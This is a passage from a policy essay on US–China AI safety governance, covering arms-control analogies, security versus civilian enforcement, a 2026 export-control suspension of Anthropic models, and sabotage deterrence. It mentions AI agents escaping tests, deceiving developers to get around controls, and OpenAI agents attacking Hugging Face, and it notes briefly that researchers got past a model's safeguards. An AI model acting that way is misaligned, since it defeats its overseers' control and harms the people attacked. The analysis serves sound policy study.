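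Compliance with AI rules is much harder to observe than compliance at sea was. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe call AI an arms control "dead zone". Civilian and military systems can be almost identical, so inspectors would have to examine a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe suggest making military AI distinguishable, for example with separate hardware or marks that outsiders can check. The closest equivalent to the naval rules might be an agreement that government AI agents identify themselves when they enter certain networks and stay out of others, such as hospital systems. Network owners could then notice some violations without inspecting anyone's laboratory. Spy agencies would ignore such a rule when it suited them, and an escaped agent might not follow it at all.

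Most people who understand the technology work for private companies. Warner and Gorshkov could promise how their captains would behave because they commanded them. Neither Trump nor Xi employs the engineers at OpenAI or Moonshot AI, though Xi has more power over his country's companies. Vaynman and Volpe therefore want leading companies to join leading states in an "AI cartel". It would set common standards for military AI and give companies that met them access to government contracts and other valuable markets. Companies would have a commercial reason to comply, but they might also use the standards to keep out competitors.

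Contact between experts is the condition that AI meets best. American and Soviet weapons scientists worked secretly in guarded laboratories, whereas many AI researchers in the United States and China publish openly and often co-write papers. Singer and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although Americans still wrote most of their safety papers without foreign co-authors. These contacts could do for AI what the 1988 experiment did for nuclear security, if governments allow them to continue.

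Ding's findings suggest that such experts could first share ideas like requiring two people to approve an agent's access to the open internet. A laboratory can publish that idea, and a rival can adopt it without learning anything about the model. Teaching a rival how to detect deception inside a particular model would be more like securing a plutonium factory, because the specialists might need access to the model itself. Some safety techniques also make AI more useful, whereas locks on warheads never made bombs more destructive. Singer and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and can make it both safer and more capable. A government may therefore hesitate to help its rival use the technique.

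Finally, AI changes faster than these agreements did. The superpowers agreed in 1971 to add satellite circuits to the hotline, and the circuits began working in 1978. The naval officers met once a year, which was often enough because destroyers handled much the same from year to year. An AI agreement that named particular tests or model sizes could be out of date before its first annual meeting, so technical staff on both sides would need authority to revise it between summits.

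## Whether only national-security institutions can enforce AI safety

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would be worth little if neither government could make its own companies keep it. Some defenders of national-security framing think that only security institutions could do so. Their argument, which owes a good deal to Aschenbrenner, has four premises:

1. AI companies won't take enough safety measures unless someone can force them to.
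2. Civilian bodies lack the legal powers, secret knowledge and skilled staff to force them.
3. Security institutions have all three.
4. Security institutions would use them to make AI safer.

The need for enforcement is the easiest part of this claim to accept. At the end of September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House that includes internal and external reviews of their work. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported that the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), but a company that broke it would face no legal penalty.

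### What security institutions can do

Governments can use security law to compel companies to disclose information. Biden's 2023 executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers of the largest models report their test results.

Security agencies can also test models against classified knowledge. A tester has to know how to build a nuclear weapon to judge whether a model's advice on building one is correct, and few people outside the weapons laboratories have that knowledge. In 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American arsenal, helped Anthropic build a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones.

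Companies need help to protect model weights from the best foreign spies. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024) described five levels of defence, the highest of which would stop the most capable states. They thought no company could yet reach that level, and that doing so would probably take help from national-security agencies. Those agencies can also use satellites, spies and intercepted messages to look for secret AI projects abroad. Export-control offices can stop a company from sending chips or other technology to foreigners.

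A civilian agency can do some of this, but not all of it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American power reactors, is a civilian agency whose staff hold security clearances. In March 1979 it ordered five reactors to shut down because engineers had found an error in a computer program used to calculate whether their pipes would survive an earthquake. Congress had given the NRC its powers, its access to secrets and its expertise.

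Civilian inspectors can help catch foreign cheating, though they may need intelligence agencies to tell them where to look. In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that their samples didn't match North Korea's account of its plutonium. American satellite photographs then showed places where North Korea might have hidden nuclear waste.

No American agency has comparable powers over AI. CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department, depends on agreements with companies and can't stop them from releasing a model. In June 2026, when the Trump administration wanted a model withdrawn, it used export controls.

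### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the public. Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small group of organizations to use in defending computer systems. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. Even its own foreign employees lost access. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

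Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the export-control office (BIS) privately impose an immediate licence requirement on a single company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds he gave. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

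Lawyers disagreed about whether those grounds were sufficient. Fable 5 users receive answers but never see the model's weights or code, and BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export. The rule on military intelligence also applies to a list of countries, whereas the order covered Canadian civilians as well as Chinese officers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), however, finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face, because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

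Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to Reuters, as cited by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*. But the letter was prompted by a report from researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. A criminal in the United States could have used the same method. Export-control law deals with foreigners, so an official who relies on it has to present the danger as foreign. In this case, the choice of institution probably encouraged officials to present a shared danger as a threat from rivals.

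The two sides still disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. An official told Axios much the same, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. CEPA reports that Anthropic says it received a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the finding was narrow and that withdrawing models over such findings would halt new releases across the industry. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right because the government published no evidence.

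Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told Congress that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he based the order on the government's own risk assessment and named CAISI when members asked who did such assessments. So even this use of a security power depended on the technical judgement of a civilian testing centre.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

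### Whether it made anyone safer

Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research.

The order may have had more effect on other companies. The testing programme in Trump's June executive order was voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that developers who ignored it now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". By then OpenAI had limited the release of its own most advanced model, citing the White House's concerns about cyberattacks, according to CEPA. This is the best evidence for the enforcement argument, because punishing one company seems to have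 put pressure on the others to comply with a voluntary programme.

The controls probably did little to improve safety directly. The dispute centred on a task that involved showing how an attacker could exploit a particular flaw. Anthropic gave this task to eight other models, and all of them succeeded, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the research at the company's request, also concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. She found that Fable 5 had refused to review some flawed code for security problems, and that the researchers had then asked it to fix the code instead.

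Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, reports in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that more than 80 security specialists objected to the shutdown. Defenders use such models to find flaws before attackers do. Mozilla had fixed 271 bugs in one release of its Firefox browser with help from an earlier Mythos model. Krikorian also cites a British test in which that model completed a simulated cyberattack in three of ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two. The difference means little with so few attempts, but the test suggests that withdrawing one company's models removed only part of the danger. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) conclude that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, and that the United States would do better to regulate it at home.

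Export controls also don't address most of the danger from loss of control. They restrict who receives a technology but not what a laboratory does with it on its own computers. OpenAI's agents could have attacked Hugging Face even if no foreigner had ever had access to the model.

### Civilian enforcement in Europe and the United States

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and order a model off the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's code of practice lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess.

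On paper, a civilian body can do to a model in Europe what Lutnick did to Fable 5, but under legal criteria that companies can read in advance. The Commission may still hesitate to use its strongest powers, especially since Trump has threatened tariffs over European rules for American technology companies. The Act also exempts military uses and most research and testing before a model reaches the market.

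American states have gone further in one respect. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their *internal* use of models. Developers must also report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around controls. These provisions bear more directly on the Hugging Face attack than export controls do. But fines are capped at $1 million per violation, and the law applies in full only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

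New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has also passed legislation. These laws are not secure, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can demand documents and sue companies that deceive the public, so it could act against a developer that lied about its safety tests. It has no power to license models.

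| Body | Can it see inside the laboratory? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes, through documents and its own tests, mainly for models on the market | Yes, in Europe |
| California | Partly, through summaries and incident reports | No |
| New York, from 2027 | Partly, through incident reports | No |
| FTC | Yes, in an investigation | Only indirectly, through the courts |
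| BIS, by "is informed" letter | Not by the letter itself | In effect, if courts accept the June theory |

Civilian bodies have the power to enforce AI safety in Europe but mostly lack it in the United States, where Congress hasn't passed a law that broadly regulates AI. American politicians made that choice and could reverse it.

### When safety and advantage conflict

A security institution with all the powers needed to enforce AI safety might still use them for other purposes. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best-documented recent case. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. CEPA notes that the government had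 reserved this label for foreign adversaries and had never applied it to an American company.

Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the Pentagon had acted in retaliation. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* (2026) quotes her as writing that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". But the Pentagon had also used a separate law, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under that law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

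The Pentagon's argument is reasonable, since elected governments, rather than companies, usually decide how armies may fight, and a commander needs to know that a supplier's software will work. The limit on surveillance concerns civil liberties more than AI safety. The limit on weapons is closer to safety, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that current models were too unreliable to choose targets alone. Under the appeals court's reading, a restriction that a developer builds in for safety can make the developer a security risk, whatever its motives.

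Within four months of that designation, the same administration punished Anthropic for having safeguards that were too weak. Security officials wanted tighter limits on how the public and foreigners could use its models, and looser limits on how the armed forces could use them. These aims are consistent, but they mean that officials may enforce safety well against outsiders and badly against themselves.

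In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate AI policy. Clayton leads the new "Super Intelligence Force", whose stated purposes include keeping America ahead. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks, its opportunities and the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The tasks Trump announced didn't include enforcement. Clayton opposes a pause in development because other countries would carry on. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that "not being first increases the identified and unidentified risks". That view would give him a reason to choose America's lead over a safety measure if the two conflicted.

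Clayton's appointment doesn't show that the job requires an intelligence background. He had run the intelligence agencies for only two months. He spent much of his career as a corporate lawyer and led the Securities and Exchange Commission, a civilian regulator that brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions under him. The force also includes Emil Michael, a Pentagon official who insisted after Lin's ruling that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported. Another member, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, is investigating AI companies while he sits on a body that is supposed to keep them ahead of China's.

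The United States tried this combination with the Atomic Energy Commission, created in 1946, which built the country's nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics complained for years that the commission was too lenient with the industry it promoted. In 1974 Congress broke it up and gave the regulation of civilian reactors to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

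### Enforcement by threat of sabotage

No domestic regulator can make another country hold back. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way to do it called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They fear that a state close to superintelligence would either dominate everyone else or lose control of its system. They expect that its rivals couldn't accept either outcome and would sabotage the project first.

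Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage would be fairly easy. A rival could recruit an employee, corrupt a training run through a cyberattack, or, as a last resort, bomb a data centre. If every government knows this, none can expect a rush to build superintelligence to succeed, so each has a reason not to try. They want governments to keep this deterrent stable by making clear which projects would provoke an attack and how they would escalate. They also want new data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

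*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival projects. Only intelligence agencies and militaries could carry out that threat, which makes this the clearest version of the argument that enforcement depends on national-security institutions. This deterrence doesn't require trust or a treaty. The paper also rejects a Manhattan Project for AI, because such a project would invite sabotage.

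MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, a government would have to strike first, based on a guess about what a laboratory was about to build. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't detect a better algorithm. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold (2025) doubts that intelligence agencies could detect a breakthrough in advance.

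Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 out of 1,000 large training runs are secret attempts to build superintelligence. An intelligence agency correctly identifies 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the ordinary runs. It would flag 18 of the secret attempts and 98 ordinary runs. A government that attacked every flagged project would hit the wrong target 98 times out of 116.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), also doubt that attacks would stop a determined state from reaching superintelligence. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that deterrence is still the best option available. Deterrence could indeed be better than an unrestrained race between states that will never trust each other. But a treaty would need the same inspections and warnings that would prevent mistaken attacks, and governments that had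 set them up might have less need to threaten sabotage.

### Dividing the work

The case for security institutions is strong for some tasks and weak for others.

| Task | Best placed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a model's advice on nuclear weapons | Security agencies | The correct answers are secret |
| Protecting weights from foreign spies | Companies, with help from security agencies | Only those agencies know the attackers' best methods |
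| Finding hidden projects abroad | Security agencies, with civilian inspectors where a treaty allows them | Inspectors need to know where to look |
| Controlling exports of chips | Export-control offices | They already license such goods |
| Requiring safety plans and incident reports | Civilian regulators | The EU and California already do it |
| Testing for loss of control | Civilian testers | They need access to the model and technical skill more than secrets |
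| Stopping a dangerous release | A civilian regulator, advised by security agencies | The company and the public can see the reasons and challenge them |
| Limiting military uses | Legislatures and courts | The armed forces would otherwise judge themselves |

Civilians do most of the work of preventing loss of control, while security agencies do much of the work of preventing theft and nuclear misuse. The work of preventing cyberattacks and the use of biological weapons is more evenly split, because companies and universities know a lot about both threats, but intelligence agencies know more about who might use them.

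Even with this division of labour, security institutions have the advantage of speed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could enforce its rules on general-purpose models only five years later, whereas Lutnick needed one letter. Someone who expects superintelligence within two years may reasonably prefer the letter to waiting for Congress. Rozenshtein still thinks Congress should write the standards and procedures for such decisions. Anthropic, which lost its two best models for more than two weeks, also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, provided the law sets out how that power works.

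## Security language that names a shared danger instead of a rival

Advocates can seek the speed of Lutnick's letter, or the money Congress gives to defence, without promising a victory over China. AI safety can be a national-security matter because AI endangers both countries. During the Cold War, an international commission made a similar argument about nuclear weapons and called it "common security".

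### Common security

In 1980 Olof Palme, a former prime minister of Sweden, brought together politicians and experts from NATO countries, the Soviet bloc and the rest of the world to study disarmament. They included Cyrus Vance, who had just been American secretary of state, and Georgi Arbatov, who ran the Soviet institute that studied the United States. Their 1982 report, *Common Security*, concluded that because a nuclear war would ruin both sides, neither could make itself safe at the other's expense. For example, when the Soviet Union aimed new missiles at Western Europe in the late 1970s, NATO decided to station its own new missiles there, which would leave Soviet leaders only minutes to judge whether a warning was false.

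Schelling had reasoned in much the same way twenty years earlier, but he expected the superpowers to go on deterring each other. Palme's commission wanted them eventually to stop relying on the threat of mutual destruction. It proposed removing short-range nuclear weapons from a strip of Central Europe, because a commander about to lose such weapons to an advancing army might fire them first. The strip would be about 300 kilometres wide, half on each side of the border between the blocs.

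NATO didn't adopt the plan. Its governments relied on those weapons to offset the Soviet bloc's larger armies, so a strip that looked fair on a map would have weakened NATO more than the Soviet bloc. The idea was better received in Moscow, where Arbatov had access to the leadership and Mikhail Gorbachev later made common security part of his foreign policy. Gorbachev also wanted to spend less on weapons, so it is hard to say how much difference the idea itself made.

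Some people at AI companies now reason the same way. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who fears an international race in which "no nation will win, and we will all lose together".

### Four questions

Four questions help to tell whether a message about AI is really about a shared danger:

1. What does the speaker want to protect?
2. From what?
3. By which measures?
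4. Could the other government say the same sentence?

The last question is the quickest to apply. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that if China took the lead in AI, America and everyone else would be in "grave danger". A Chinese official could say that only after swapping the two countries. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, came close to doing so the next day. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that he accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. He didn't name the United States, but it was clear which country he meant, so leaving out a rival's name isn't enough to pass the test. Amodei also warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet, and either government could repeat that warning unchanged.

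A sentence can also pass because it commits neither government to anything. Both could say, for example, that AI should benefit humanity. The third question helps exclude such sentences because measures are harder to keep vague.

### Two calls for a slower pace

At the end of July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a short open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve too fast for people to understand or control. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow progress deliberately.

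OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and its wording helps explain why. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested the signers might have had the Trump administration's recent restrictions on new models in mind. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter's phrase "emerging risks" could mean models that break out of test environments or machines that wipe out humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks this was deliberate and wise, because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was.

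Amodei signed the letter and went further six weeks later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he argues that companies should slow down now because AI has begun to speed up AI development and because the attack on Hugging Face showed what a badly behaved swarm of agents could do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

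He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones. Now he believes that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators:** Each company gives outside testers the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
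- **Democratic coordination:** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- **Global coordination:** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and take the difficulty of verifying them seriously.

Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", almost exactly what Jake Sullivan said before the 2022 chip controls. He asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips, to crack down on smuggling, and to stop companies in authoritarian countries from copying American models through distillation.

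The table applies the four questions to the letter, Amodei's essay, Brundage and Werner's 2025 essay, and the Brookings collection that opens with Chan's essay. The collection came out of a dialogue with Tsinghua University.

| Text | What to protect | From what | Measures | Could Beijing say it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | AI's benefits and people's control over AI | AI research that outruns human control | Tools for slowing down, developed internationally | Nearly all of it |
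| Amodei | The United States, other democracies and the world | Loss of control, misuse, and a Chinese lead | Evaluators and agreed limits; chip controls | The warnings about AI, but not those about China |
| Brundage and Werner | Human survival and American leadership | Loss of control, misuse, and escalation between the two countries | A verifiable deal, reassurance for Beijing, and continued competition | The part about survival, but not about American leadership |
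| Brookings–Tsinghua essays | Infrastructure and public safety in both countries | Misuse by non-state actors | Common safeguards, shared information and emergency channels | Yes; Chinese contributors largely do |

Brundage and Werner want America to lead too, but some of the measures they propose would help China directly. For example, they suggest that the US government pay to repair security flaws in open-source software on a large scale. Chinese hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, so they would become safer without any negotiation. Brundage and Werner expect such spending to show Beijing that the United States isn't racing recklessly.

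### Beijing's answer

China's government replied to Amodei's essay within two days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI. *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) points out in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as if it were White House policy.

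Most of these objections concerned the measures against China, not the slower pace. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. If Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing power, asked Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

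Amodei could answer that the superpowers signed arms control agreements while competing hard, and that China will bargain more seriously if it is behind. Bauschard (2026), a critic, agrees with him in *The Race to What?* that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, alliances and armies. Amodei can't easily avoid that question, because he warns about swarms himself. In terms of the race model, he raised both his readers' estimate of the danger and their enmity.

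Naming China as a rival also didn't protect Amodei from being accused of helping it. Trump said that efforts to slow AI were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Leavy (2026) made the same accusation in the headline *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. So the rival framing angered Beijing and won Amodei little support at the White House, at least that week. Trump might have reacted even more sharply to an essay that left China out, and one case can't show whether angering Beijing to win support in Washington is usually a bad trade.

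### When the measure favours one side

If Amodei had dropped the chip controls and every mention of China, and had asked all companies to slow down equally, the slowdown would still have kept American companies ahead for longer, because they already lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten throttling to bring China to a mutual deal. That threat would bring the rivalry back through the policy measures, even if the language never mentioned China.

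Advocates face a related problem when they answer American critics. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans by distilling their models, reading their research and copying their proven methods. If American companies held new models back for six more months of testing, Chinese companies would wait longer to learn from them, so the real gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

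This argument is a useful reply to anyone who calls a safety test a gift to China, and it doesn't make China seem more threatening. But it fails the fourth question. An official in Washington may accept a slowdown because it preserves the American lead, while an official in Beijing who reads the same article may reject it for that reason. Advocates would do better to use the argument for rules the United States can adopt alone, such as longer testing, than for a joint limit that needs China's consent.

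### The easiest common ground

Focusing on misuse by non-state actors avoids this problem because neither government has to hold back its own AI. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, thinks cooperation is easier on this issue than on military or economic matters, mainly because both countries want to stop third parties from misusing AI. Zheng writes that the objective is "not to constrain each other's AI development" but to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from non-state actors.

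Chan proposes three measures. The two countries could agree on safeguards against cyber, chemical and biological misuse, so that a criminal refused by an American model couldn't turn to a less restricted Chinese one. They could share what they know about people who have tried to misuse models, such as the prompts they used. And they could set up an emergency channel, in case someone attacks one country and makes the attack appear to come from the other.

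Even these measures would affect the two countries differently. Users can strip the safeguards from published model weights, so effective rules might have to restrict publication, which would mostly burden Chinese companies. Sharing information about common dangers could also help Beijing suppress criticism. Chan counts chatbots that spread malicious rumours among those dangers. Chinese police might accuse a dissident of spreading such rumours, and an American company might then hand over the dissident's prompts.

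The more serious limitation of this common ground is that the safeguards making a public chatbot refuse terrorists do nothing about an agent that escapes from a test inside a laboratory. The emergency channel comes closer to addressing this, because tracing an escaped agent requires much the same technical records as finding out whether a terrorist faked the source of an attack. Slowing the development of more capable systems would require the mutual restraint that Zheng sets aside.

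Military AI is harder to present as a shared danger than a terrorist's pathogen, which threatens both governments, because each government wants its own armed forces to have better AI than the other's. Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor to the collection, doubts that measures against misuse will work unless the major powers act with a shared purpose instead of using the technology against each other. The agreement on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons suggests that the two governments can sometimes treat a narrow military danger as shared, particularly when neither has to give up anything it wants.

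### What listeners hear

People interpret a message partly by what they already know about the speaker. Anthropic endorsed the July letter, which names no rival, but its earlier *2028* paper discussed "AI dominance" and credited export controls with preserving the democracies' lead in computing power. A Chinese official who had read both could reasonably see the letter as another way to protect that lead. Governments have the same difficulty. Bessent's speech about avoiding misunderstandings came five days before new chip limits.

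Advocates who stop naming a rival also risk losing support at home, though the evidence is too thin to show whether they would lose votes. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey experiment, neither the nationalist message nor the one about common humanity had a measurable effect. The July letter attracted well-known scientists and executives from competing companies, which is impressive for a message that names no rival. However, its signers were about 4 per cent of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI teams, according to a count that Mowshowitz reprints, and people who build AI may be easier to alarm about it than members of Congress.

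Advocates who don't invoke a rival need another way to persuade politicians to act. Brundage and Werner appeal to Trump's stated wish to be remembered as a peacemaker, and note that he once compared AI to "the rabbit that gets away". Recent events may be more persuasive. In the Hugging Face attack, an American company's agents broke into another American company, so a senator can explain why it matters without mentioning China. Mowshowitz writes that before the attack he would have called it premature to force laboratories to slow down, but that afterwards he thought OpenAI in particular might need to halt and fix its models. He was already worried about AI, so his change of mind is weak evidence of how an unworried senator would react.
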